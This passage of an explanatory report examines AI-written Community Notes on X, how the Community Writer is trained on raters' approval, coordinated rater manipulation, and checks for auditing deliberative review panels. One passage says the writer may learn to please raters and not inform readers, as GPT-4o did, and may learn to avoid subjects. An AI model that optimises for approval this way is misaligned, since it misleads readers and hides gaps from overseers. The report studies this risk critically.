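The human success rate varies more across studies than the AI rate. People can write a note about any post, including obscure ones that attract few raters, while AI writers can work only on posts that users have already flagged or questioned. When Li and Bakker limited the comparison to flagged or questioned posts, the human success rate was about twice as high as in the other two studies. Much of the AI advantage in the broader comparisons may therefore come from differences in which posts people and AI writers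 write about.

Timing also put Li and Bakker's AI writer at a disadvantage. X gave it access to a post only after enough users had flagged the post, while people could write a note as soon as they noticed a problem. On posts with both human and AI notes, 66% of the human notes came first. Earlier notes have longer to collect ratings, and the median human note received 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the median AI note.

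A note with fewer ratings gets a lower score, even if its raters are equally pleased, because the model's penalty pulls its score further towards zero. Suppose the penalty has the same effect as ten extra ratings that each imply a score of zero, and the real ratings alone imply a score of 0.5. With 51 ratings, the final score is 0.5 × 51/61, or 0.42, and X publishes the note. With 22 ratings, the score is 0.5 × 22/32, or 0.34, and X does not publish the note.

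To remove this handicap, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored slightly higher, averaging 0.21 against 0.18. The difference in how many notes would have been published was not statistically significant. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, 71% of the comparisons were ties, and the AI note won 54% of the rest. The evidence therefore supports a slight preference among raters for this AI writer's notes, much smaller than the two-to-one lead in the R Street Institute's figures.

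The advantage of AI notes also depended on who was rating. On a scale from 0 to 1, left-leaning and neutral raters scored AI notes about 0.1 higher than human ones, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. Li and Bakker describe the AI notes as receiving more positive ratings across the political spectrum, which is accurate but omits how small the difference was on the right.

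The R Street Institute prefers another measure, the share of notes rated helpful among those that received a verdict. AI notes lead on this measure by 88.8% to 68.5%. But only about a fifth of the AI notes had received a verdict, and the measure leaves out all those on which raters remained divided, so it is a poor guide to how well the other four-fifths would do.

### Corrections that nobody needed

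Raters can attach reasons to their ratings, and these show a consistent weakness in AI notes. In the R Street Institute's data, raters marked the note as not needed in 50.6% of unfavourable ratings of AI notes, compared with 42.4% for human notes. One AI note correctly identified the origin of a meme character but missed that the post was a joke. Li and Bakker saw the same problem with AI notes on satire and personal opinion.

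Raters were also more likely to praise the AI notes for good sources and neutral language. Li and Bakker's AI writer cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes, compared with 1.6% of human notes. It did best on health claims and conspiracy theories, which established sources cover well, and had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

Both findings came from models that newer ones have surpassed, but the weakness matters for any review of moderation. Good sources don't help an AI writer that takes an in-joke literally. The human raters caught many of these mistakes because they knew how people talk on X. They would be less likely to catch a mistake if spotting it required knowing group B's dialect.

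### A few writers, many notes

AI writers soon became the main source of published notes. They wrote 13.9% of published notes in the seven months the R Street Institute studied. The news site Indicator found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, replied that the growing number of published AI notes shows that people value them.

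Miller and colleagues report that by June a single program, X's own Community Writer, which runs on several accounts, was writing 41% of proposed notes and 52% of published ones. Its notes were therefore about one and a half times as likely to be published as all others. They received only 22% of all ratings.

Coleman's reply is reasonable, since each published note did win support from both sides, but raters can approve only what someone has proposed. If one writer habitually overlooks a language or subject and volunteers do not fill the gap, the public sees no notes on it, however balanced the raters are. X also designed the review process and now supplies much of the material its volunteers review.

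Miller and colleagues argue that the AI notes add to human work instead of replacing it. The number of notes published each day, by people and AI together, rose 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. Among posts with a published note in June, 42% had no note proposed by a person, and 30% had none proposed by an AI. They interpret the 42% as a sign that people saw the AI note, found it helpful and decided not to write another. That may be true of some people, but others may never have seen the post, or may have lost interest in writing notes because an AI usually wrote one first, and the totals don't distinguish between these explanations.

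### Training a writer on raters' approval

The Community Writer uses raters' past decisions at almost every step:

1. One model predicts which posts are likely to get a published note and drops many of the others.
2. Two versions of the language model Grok draft notes. One has had extra training on what raters previously found helpful.
3. Several filters reject weak drafts. One predicts raters' verdicts, and another compares each draft with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures. A further filter checks whether the cited sources support notes about images and video.
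4. After publication to raters, another model checks the incoming ratings every minute. It can delete a note after only three ratings if failure looks very likely.

The case for this design is that volunteers have limited time. In June, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings, so X could hardly have published them, however good they were. Miller and colleagues calculate that 29% of ratings on Community Writer notes went to notes that were eventually published, compared with 17% of ratings on notes by top human writers.

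The writer may learn to please raters instead of informing readers, as GPT-4o did. Community Notes has better protection because a note has to please people on both political sides. But if both sides share a mistake, a writer trained on their approval will learn to repeat it. In the invented example, raters who approved one false warning about the dialect would teach the writer to produce more of them, and the rising publication rate would look like progress.

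The writer may also learn to avoid some subjects. The first model passes only 17.1% of the posts on the largest of X's lists of candidates. The full list included 73.4% of the posts on which people had written a successful note, and the shortened list included 55.8%, so the model discarded about a quarter of the listed posts that had successful notes. If raters seldom agree about a war, the model will have few successful notes about it to learn from, predict more failures and pass fewer posts about it to the writer.

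Quotas strengthen this incentive. X calculates each AI writer's hit rate by subtracting the number of notes that raters found unhelpful from the number they found helpful, then dividing by the writer's total number of notes. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, while 20% allows up to 500. A writer that achieved 20% on celebrity gossip and 10% on a war could publish ten times as many notes by sticking to gossip. The quotas protect volunteers from a flood of poor notes, but X could reduce this side effect by calculating hit rates separately for each subject.

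Early deletion gives the first few raters a lot of influence. If group B made up 20% of raters, about half the time none of the first three people to rate a note would be from that group. An organiser using a similar tool could keep a random sample of the notes marked for deletion, collect more ratings on them and check how often the early prediction was wrong.

### What the agreement requirement costs

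Truong and colleagues report that X published only 8.3% of the notes submitted between January 2021 and January 2025, and that publication took 26 hours on average. They also cite research in which 74% of misleading posts with an accurate note never displayed it. Meta published about 6% of notes in the early months of its own programme.

Delay reduces the value of the notes that do appear, because posts spread fastest when they are new. The R Street Institute found a median wait of about six hours for notes that reached a verdict, and a mean of 21 to 22 hours because some took far longer. These figures exclude the time before someone writes the note. In June 2026, half the posts on X's largest list for AI writers were more than three hours old when they reached it, and half the posts on the smallest list were more than ten hours old.

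Some notes fail because too few people rate them, which would also happen under a simple majority rule. It is difficult to separate this cause from the agreement requirement. The R Street Institute counted 7,040 AI notes that lacked ratings. By its figures, another 15,500 or so, about half of all AI notes, remained undecided because their ratings split along political lines. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings, which points more towards a shortage of raters, but their figure also includes human notes and covers a different month.

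The agreement requirement blocks a larger share of notes on the most divisive subjects. X published 5.7% of human-written notes about politics and 7.1% of those about war, compared with 8.9% of human-written notes overall. A false claim about an election may go uncorrected because supporters of the candidate who benefits from it reject every correction. The R Street Institute supports the programme but concedes that the most socially valuable AI-written notes are the least likely to reach users.

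Defenders reply that a correction accepted by only one side would not persuade the people who most need it, and might discredit the programme. Some evidence suggests that the notes X publishes are good. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which 97% of sampled notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, and another in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. Both studies cover only notes that passed the test, so they cannot measure the harm done when accurate notes fail it.

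Better writing may also help more notes on divisive subjects get published. X published 15.8% of AI notes about politics, nearly three times the rate for human notes. Wording explains only part of the difference, because AI writers work on a different set of posts. Still, the figure suggests that raters do not reject every note on a divisive subject.

The R Street Institute estimates that rating all 7,040 neglected AI notes would result in about 6,200 more being published. This estimate assumes the neglected notes would succeed as often as those that already have a verdict. Raters may have skipped many of them because the post was obscure or the note was dull, so the real number is probably lower.

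As with double thresholds, the default outcome matters a lot. When raters on X don't agree, a misleading post stays up without a note. A bridging rule suits decisions to attach an official-looking statement better than decisions to undo a possible injustice. "Needs More Ratings" is also a misleading label for a note that hundreds of people have rated and disagreed about. An organiser should keep separate lists of the items nobody looked at and the items people disagreed on.

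### When AI drafts and people revise

X introduced Collaborative Notes in February 2026, which involve volunteers earlier in the process. An AI program drafts a note, raters can suggest changes as well as judge it, and the program may then write a new version. De and colleagues examined all 19,146 versions written by early May.

On average, both the final and the best versions of the collaborative notes scored higher than the first drafts, and notes with more revisions gained more. But only 1.8% reached published status, a far smaller share than for notes written by people or AI alone. The median collaborative note had five raters, compared with 23 for human notes and 12 for other AI notes. Only 41% of those who rated a first version came back to rate the second, so each revision had to attract mostly new raters.

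The low rate may partly reflect which posts received collaborative notes. Of these posts, 76.5% had no other kind of note, and other writers may have passed over them because they were harder to address or less visible.

A small, experienced group supplied most of the feedback. People who rated collaborative notes were more politically polarised than those who rated other notes, and had given more ratings (936 on average, compared with 252). Improvements tended to be larger after suggestions from heavy users and smaller after suggestions from people at the political extremes, though both differences were modest. Experience seems useful, but the people who guide a draft do not represent X's raters, let alone its users.

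### Organised raters

A rule that depends on past ratings can fail if enough people rate dishonestly. Truong and colleagues tested this with simulations, because researchers can't directly observe real raters' motives. They created 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, assigned each note a true level of helpfulness and slant, and generated 1.8 million ratings. They then ran X's open-source scoring program on the ratings and compared its decisions with the values they had assigned.

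Limited and uneven data led the program to make many mistakes even when every rater was honest. When all raters judged all notes, it suppressed about 1% of the helpful ones. With ratings as thinly spread as they are on X, it suppressed 30% to 40% of helpful notes under the most favourable conditions, and more than 80% when raters differed greatly in leniency.

The researchers then added raters who marked down helpful notes with one slant. When these made up about 20% of all raters, X's program published almost none of the targeted notes that deserved publication, but other notes were barely affected. In populations that were polarised, or in which people mostly rated notes from one side, as few as 5% of raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

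The program filters out raters who disagree too often with its final verdicts. This worked while dishonest raters were rare. Once there were enough of them to change the verdicts, the filter could no longer detect them, because their ratings now matched the verdicts. Weighting reviewers by their agreement with past majorities, discussed earlier, is dangerous for the same reason.

Several assumptions limit these results. Truong and colleagues assumed that dishonest raters could tell which notes were helpful and that everyone's bias could be placed on a single scale. They simulated the basic model and its filter, without X's other safeguards. The real data guiding their simulation included 1.15 million raters, so 5% would be nearly 58,000 people. Few campaigns could organise that many, although a platform or language community with fewer raters would be easier to overwhelm.

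Selvam and colleagues, of Stanford and X, tested the core model offline on real ratings. They found that a small coordinated group could have pushed up to 10.7% of notes with below-average scores over the publication threshold by creating a false appearance of diverse support. The result confirms the simulations' finding that the core model is vulnerable, but to the promotion of weak notes more than to the suppression of good ones. The test also left out X's additional safeguards, so neither paper shows how often manipulation succeeds in practice.

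### Defences and their side effects

Selvam and colleagues describe several protections that X has added around the core model. X added the last one in the table in response to their findings.

| Defence | What it does | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Phone verification | Makes fake accounts more expensive | Can exclude genuine volunteers |
| Detection of raters who act together | Drops suspicious ratings or recalculates scores without them | May catch honest people who simply think alike |
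| Recalculation without the most active 0.1% of raters | Holds back notes that depend on very heavy users | Slows notes when experienced raters are right |
| Minimum number of helpful ratings from each side | Stops notes with support from only one side | Relies on the software's guess about each rater's side |
| Comparison with ratings that X requested | Holds back notes that do much better among people who found them unprompted | Leaves fewer ratings to judge from |

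The last of these resembles the random sample of cases recommended earlier. People who find a note on their own may have come as part of a campaign, while X chooses whom to ask. A smaller review could do the same by sending some items to randomly selected members and comparing their verdict with the open vote.

Stricter checks, such as requiring more ratings or older accounts, make cheating harder, but they also delay honest notes and discourage new volunteers. X publishes its scoring code and, after 48 hours, its ratings. This helps people looking for weaknesses to exploit, but it also made all of these independent studies possible.

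Truong and colleagues suggest watching for sudden changes in how many notes X publishes from each group. In their simulations, organised suppression cut the publication rate for targeted notes from around 20% to around 1%, while the rate for other notes rose slightly. Suppose X normally publishes 20 of every 100 notes that correct false claims about group B, and the number falls to five in one month. Chance alone would produce a number that low less than once in 10,000 months. If the rate for other notes hasn't changed, someone should check who rated those 100 notes.

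The fall could have an innocent cause, such as a new AI writer that misunderstands the dialect or a month of unusually divisive news. The notes also need to be grouped without using the scoring model. Truong and colleagues found that the model's estimates of slant can become unreliable during an attack, so grouping notes by those estimates could hide the attacked notes among the others. Sorting notes by subject or language, with people checking a sample of the labels, would avoid that problem.

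## Checking a finished review and recording dissent

X publishes its ratings and scoring code, so outsiders can look for manipulation. Most organisers publish only a short statement of the verdict, so a regulator, journalist or manager deciding whether to rely on it needs to ask for the data behind it and then run six checks.

Suppose the platform in the invented example sets up a panel to judge 20 removed posts in group B's dialect, including the disputed one. First, 500 users, 100 of them from group B, rate 200 comments about the classifier, and staff condense the comments into a five-statement summary. The platform then recruits 50 other people for the panel, and 40 finish. Afterward, it announces that "a representative panel agreed that we were right to remove the post". All the figures below are invented, and every check reveals a fault.

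| Check | Result in the record | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reviewers who finished | 36 from A, 4 from B (10%) | Group B is 20% of users |
| 2. Votes on the disputed post | Show of hands: 37 to 3 for the removal | First private vote: 24 to 16. Last private vote: 25 to 15 |
| 3a. Speaking time | Five members: 60%. The four from B: 2% | Equal shares: 12.5% and 10% |
| 3b. Ratings | Ten comments received 75% of all ratings | They were 5% of the comments |
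| 4. Raters who approve nothing in the summary | 16% | 6% of group A, 56% of group B |
| 5. Share who say the removal was wrong | 37.5% unweighted | 42% with population weights, 54% with equal weight for the two groups |
| 6. Second panel | Same verdict on 11 of 20 posts | 11 expected by chance |

### The reviewers who finished

The organiser should first compare the reviewers with the population and with the affected group. This requires a record of each reviewer's traits and of who stayed to the end. The platform's panel was representative on the first day, when ten of its 50 members came from group B. Six of those ten then left, compared with four of the 40 from group A. If leaving were unrelated to group membership, a loss that uneven would occur in about one review in 500, so the organiser should ask the six why they left.

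Researchers in Singapore had a similar problem. In *Effects of Moderation and Opinion Heterogeneity on Attitude towards the Online Deliberation* (2019), they report that their participants matched the population in the first survey, but older and less tech-savvy people then dropped out. They suggest recruiting extra people from such groups at the start.

The auditor should also compare the four remaining members with group B as a whole. For example, all four might be over 50 when people under 30 wrote most of the group's removed posts. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) describes a test for such gaps. In its simplest version, the auditor defines a distance between people, such as the number of traits on which they differ, and treats each person's closest panel member as their representative. With *n* people and *k* seats, a group of *n/k* people is large enough to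 claim a seat. The panel fails if at least *n/k* people are all closer to the same person outside the panel than to any member.

The platform has a million users and 40 panel members finished the review, so the threshold is 25,000 users. If group B includes 60,000 people under 30, a young speaker of the dialect would be closer to all of them than anyone on the panel is, so the panel fails.

This check covers only the traits the organiser recorded. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) showed people two profiles and asked which person would better represent someone with their background, experiences and concerns. An organiser could ask members of group B the same question to find out which traits it should have recorded.

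### Votes before and after discussion

The second check requires the private votes from before and after the discussion, and any public vote. In the example, 37 people raised their hands for the removal, but only 25 supported it in the last private ballot, one more than before the discussion. At least 12 members therefore publicly endorsed a verdict that they rejected in private. Announcing that the panel "agreed" is consensus capture, because 15 of its 40 members did not support the removal in the final private ballot.

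An exit survey is a poor substitute for the ballots. In an experiment described below, some participants reported that their views had shifted, although their measured support for the policies had barely changed. If the organiser has only a show of hands, the auditor cannot tell real agreement from pretended agreement. Even complete ballots don't show why people changed their votes.

### Who spoke, and what people rated

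For the third check, the auditor needs a recording or transcript of the meeting and a log of ratings. The four members from group B spoke for 2% of the time, a fifth of an equal share, although they were the most likely to understand the posts.

The ratings show popularity bias. The 500 users gave 6,000 ratings, 4,500 of them to the ten comments at the top of the page. The other 190 comments received about eight each, too few to show which had wide support. When a crowd does the rating, the auditor should also calculate what share of ratings came from the most active raters, and look for a sudden fall in approvals for one group's items, the warning sign described for Community Notes.

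If some panel members spoke much more than others, the auditor should read the transcript before concluding that anyone dominated the result. A dialect speaker may have needed only 30 seconds to explain a phrase, and a talkative member may have been answering other people's questions.

### People missing from the summary

The fourth check is to count the participants who approve of nothing in the summary. This requires an answer from every participant on every statement in it. Organisers rarely have all these answers at the end of a review because, as *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) explains, people on these sites vote only on the comments they are shown. The organiser usually has to send the finished summary back to participants to get the missing answers.

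In the example, 80 of the 500 raters approve of none of the five statements in the summary. A different selection of statements might have lowered that figure. When Revel and colleagues required justified representation in lists of real comments, more people had a comment they approved of. The overall figure also doesn't show the difference between the groups, as more than half of group B's raters approve of none of the statements.

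In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, people wrote down their own opinion before rating, from 1 to 5, how well a summary captured it. This order seems wise because reading a fluent summary first could influence how people describe their own view.

An organiser can pass this check by including a platitude in the summary, such as "the platform should treat its users fairly", so that nearly everyone approves of at least one statement. The auditor should therefore also look at how much support each statement has and where it appears in the list. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) has separate measures for coverage, endorsement and order.

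### Other weights and a second panel

The fifth check recalculates the verdict under other reasonable weights, which requires the votes broken down by group. In the last private ballot, 12 of the 36 members from group A and three of the four from group B said the removal was wrong. The removal stands if each group is weighted by its share of users, but is overturned if the two groups count equally. The verdict changes once group B has more than 40% of the weight.

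A verdict that holds under every reasonable weighting is safer to rely on than this one. But the calculation cannot show which weighting is right, or recover the opinions of the six members of group B who left. The equal-weight result also depends on very few people, and would drop from 54% to 42% if one of the three changed sides. The auditor should choose the alternative weights before seeing the votes, for the same reason that organisers should.

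For the last check, the organiser recruits a second panel in the same way and gives it the same files, without showing it the first panel's verdicts. In the example, the first panel restored five of the 20 posts and the second restored eight, but both restored only two of the same posts. They both upheld the same nine removals, so they agreed on 11 cases. Two panels that picked five and eight posts at random would also agree on 11 cases on average. Only the second panel restored the disputed post.

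With 20 cases, chance could move the number of matches by about four in either direction, so the panels may agree slightly more often than this suggests. Still, nobody should present the first panel's decision on a single post as what any fair panel would have decided. Even strong agreement would not have proved the verdicts correct, because two panels can miss the same thing.

A second panel is expensive, but it can judge a random sample of the cases to reduce the cost. Simulated members would be much cheaper, but *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) found that AI personas do not reliably reproduce the population's pattern of opinions. If the organiser can supply only one item of data, the auditor should probably ask for the private votes by group, which can be used to detect both false agreement and a verdict that depends on the weights.

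### Reporting disagreement

The platform could have published an accurate result in a few lines: 40 people finished the review, four of them from group B. In the last private ballot, 25 supported the removal and 15 opposed it. Twelve of the 36 members from group A and three of the four from group B opposed it.

For small groups, counts are better than percentages, because "75% of group B" sounds like far more than three people in a group of four. Publishing either figure can also expose individuals, because if all four had voted the same way, anyone who knew the members would know how each of them voted. The organiser should ask a small group for permission before publishing its figures.

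Vote counts don't show why people disagreed, so dissenters should be able to write a minority statement. An organiser's summary may blur the dispute. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, imagines a consultation in which people are split over whether to fund rural clinics or urban hospitals, but the AI summary reports broad agreement on "expanding healthcare infrastructure". Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes that every AI-drafted statement should contain at least one minority criticism and a line naming the conflict that remains. This would help, but the dissenters still would not choose the wording.

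The 15 dissenters in the example may disagree with one another. Those from group B might write that the phrase is friendly, while some from group A might accept that it is rude but think the platform is too strict. The organiser should therefore allow more than one statement. The organiser should also collect the statements through an anonymous form, because at least 12 of the dissenters did not want to dissent in front of the others.

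A minority statement gives the losing side another chance to argue its case, and an organised bloc could use it for publicity. Limiting the statement's length and letting the majority correct factual errors would reduce this problem. Leaving the statement out would do more harm, since readers would have no way to learn what the 15 people objected to.

Organisers should also permit "no agreement" as a result. If the platform had announced in advance that it would report agreement only if two-thirds of the members supported a verdict in private, the 25 votes (62.5%) would have led to a result of "no agreement". Without that option, a facilitator under pressure to deliver a verdict has a reason to keep the discussion going until enough members raise their hands.

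When a panel reports "no agreement", someone must still decide what happens to the post, and members who like the current situation can block any change by refusing to agree. This outcome therefore suits recommendations about future policy better than rulings on single cases, where a majority verdict published with the exact split usually makes more sense.

### Do the losers accept the result?

*AI and Collective Decisions* tested whether hearing other people's experiences makes a lost vote easier to accept. The researchers asked 181 American crowd workers to vote on three proposals, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour. They then told every participant that the decision had gone against them, because people examine a procedure's fairness most closely when they lose.

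The experiment varied two things, which produced four groups of 42 to 48 people. About half the participants first gave a 45-minute spoken interview to an AI program about their lives and their views on work. After voting, about half of all participants saw a chart that placed each interviewee by how much a language model predicted they would support the proposal. Those who saw the chart had to open three profiles, from people with low, medium and high predicted support, and could listen to recordings of these people describing their experiences.

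| Outcome | Effect of seeing the chart, in standard deviations | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding how the decision was reached | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| Trust in the process | 0.71 | below 0.001 |
| Willingness to comply with the decision | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Feeling that one's input mattered | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Measured support for the policies | 0.10 | 0.32 |

The chart clearly increased trust. Its effect on acceptance was about half as large and narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5% level. People did not adopt the opposing view, so any acceptance came from people who still disagreed.

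These figures describe participants who had not been interviewed. Among those who had, the gain in trust was only about 0.18. The researchers suggest that the interviewees felt more invested and so reacted more negatively to losing. This may be a problem for panels, whose members often invest several days. However, the interview alone made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations.

The experiment also suggests that trust can be a misleading measure of quality. The researchers staged the decisions, fixed the outcomes in advance, and chose which profiles appeared on the chart so that average support matched the announced result. Participants still placed more trust in the process. A platform could increase trust in a captured review in the same way, so a high satisfaction survey score cannot replace the six checks.

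No real policy depended on the votes, so the answers about compliance had no real consequences. The researchers also could not separate the effect of the recorded voices from that of the chart. In follow-up interviews with 22 participants, one complained that majority support was no reason for a decision, because it didn't show whether the policy would be good for business. Others wanted to see how people had voted, read why a proposal had passed or failed, and have a chance to vote again.

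### From verdict to action

Some organisers bind themselves to the result. Meta, for example, has committed to follow the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts, but it can decline the Board's wider recommendations. Platforms can ignore the rulings of Appeals Centre Europe. A public agency may lack the legal power to let a panel make its decision.

An organiser that keeps the right to reject a verdict should at least promise to publish its reasons by a fixed date. This takes little effort and makes a rejection visible. The organiser should make the promise, and name the person who will respond, before the panel meets. Otherwise it can publicise the recommendations it likes and say nothing about the others.

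There is little evidence on how often participation changes an AI system. Mushkani's mapping of 131 participatory projects, described earlier, cannot supply a rate because it does not count how many decisions changed as a result of participation. It included only projects that documented a way for people to influence decisions, so all 131 have one. This entry rule probably also helps explain why the mapping classes only six projects as public consultations, against 39 as community-led. Only 29 records give an end date, which makes it harder to follow what became of the rest.

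*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) checked the documents of four urban AI projects for five kinds of information. Three projects fully described how they recruited people, but only one stated what it paid them. None fully documented which contributions had led to which changes, though three did so in part. Four selected projects cannot represent the field, and a project may have listened to people without writing it down, but nobody outside the project could then confirm that it had.

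Mushkani proposes a participation ledger to fill this gap. In the invented example, it could work as follows:

1. A member of group B explains what a dialect phrase means. The ledger records the explanation as a contribution, with that person's role, consent, pay and any limits on reuse.
2. The platform retrains its classifier and records the change, with a link to the contribution.
3. Staff turn the complaint into a test that anyone can repeat, such as 50 harmless posts containing the phrase. They run it on the old and new versions and record both results.
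4. They repeat the test on every later version. If one fails, an authorised representative of group B can issue a "capability voucher", a formal request to pause automatic removals in the dialect until the platform fixes the problem.
5. The contributor can earn credits when the test catches a fault, which the platform may convert into pay.

New entries add to the log without replacing old ones, so later tampering would be detectable. The test is the most useful part, because it would reveal if an update undid an earlier improvement. But the ledger records the organisation's own account of what it changed and why, which may be wrong. A voucher is binding only if the organisation has agreed to obey it or a contract requires it to. Mushkani has checked that the format can hold the necessary data, but nobody has yet used the ledger in a working public service. He also warns that organisations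 might fill in the fields without sharing any power, and that detailed records could expose participants.

Participants also need a way to challenge an organiser's summary of their comments. In Zaghouani's proposal, anyone can flag a clause, attach their original comment and explain the problem in up to 100 words. Each person gets three challenges per round, with a slightly higher limit for members of small groups. The system offers two or three new wordings, and unresolved disputes go to a human facilitator. If 20% of active participants object to a text, the organiser must reconsider it.

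This threshold could be too high to protect the people it should. In the example, the 80 of 500 raters who approve of nothing in the summary make up 16%, so they could not force a reconsideration even if all of them objected. Group B has exactly 100 raters, and every one of them would have to object. A lower threshold for objections from within one group would work better, although the organiser would again have to verify who belongs to the group. Zaghouani presents the proposal as a design for future experiments and reports no results.

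### When the organiser sets the agenda

A review can pass all six checks and still mislead. Suppose the platform repairs every fault in the example, but picks 20 posts on which it expects the panel to side with it, and asks only whether each removal followed its rules. The panel is representative, its members vote freely and a second panel agrees with it. But neither panel gets a chance to recommend that the platform stop using the classifier on the dialect. The Brussels jury on power cuts faced a similar restriction.

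Critics conclude that a company or agency can capture a review by setting its agenda. Mushkani warns that organisations may use participation to legitimise outcomes they have already chosen. Zaghouani considers AI-supported deliberation inappropriate where participants lack real influence. Weinberg argues that public bodies with few technical staff buy tools they cannot evaluate and routinely waive their right to audit them, so a private supplier may end up deciding which comments a panel reads.

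The organiser can reasonably set limits, because it knows which changes are possible and a panel with no limits may spend its time on matters that the organiser cannot alter. But this does not justify keeping the limits secret. The organiser can publish the questions it rejected and the rule for choosing cases, and let someone outside the organisation draw the cases. It can also let a set share of members, perhaps a quarter, add a question.

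Weinberg recommends letting participants correct AI-written summaries before decision makers see them, and having independent auditors help trace what happened to the recommendations. He would bar any summary tool that protects dissenting and rare views less well than human summarisers do. Zaghouani adds contract terms that govern how the organiser may use the results, and exit surveys on whether the organiser dealt with people's challenges.

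Neither author offers evidence that these proposed safeguards prevent capture. An auditor whom the platform hires and pays has a reason to be lenient, so it would be better for a regulator or an independent funder to appoint one. If the organiser won't disclose how it chose the question and the cases, readers should take the verdict as an answer only to that question about those cases.
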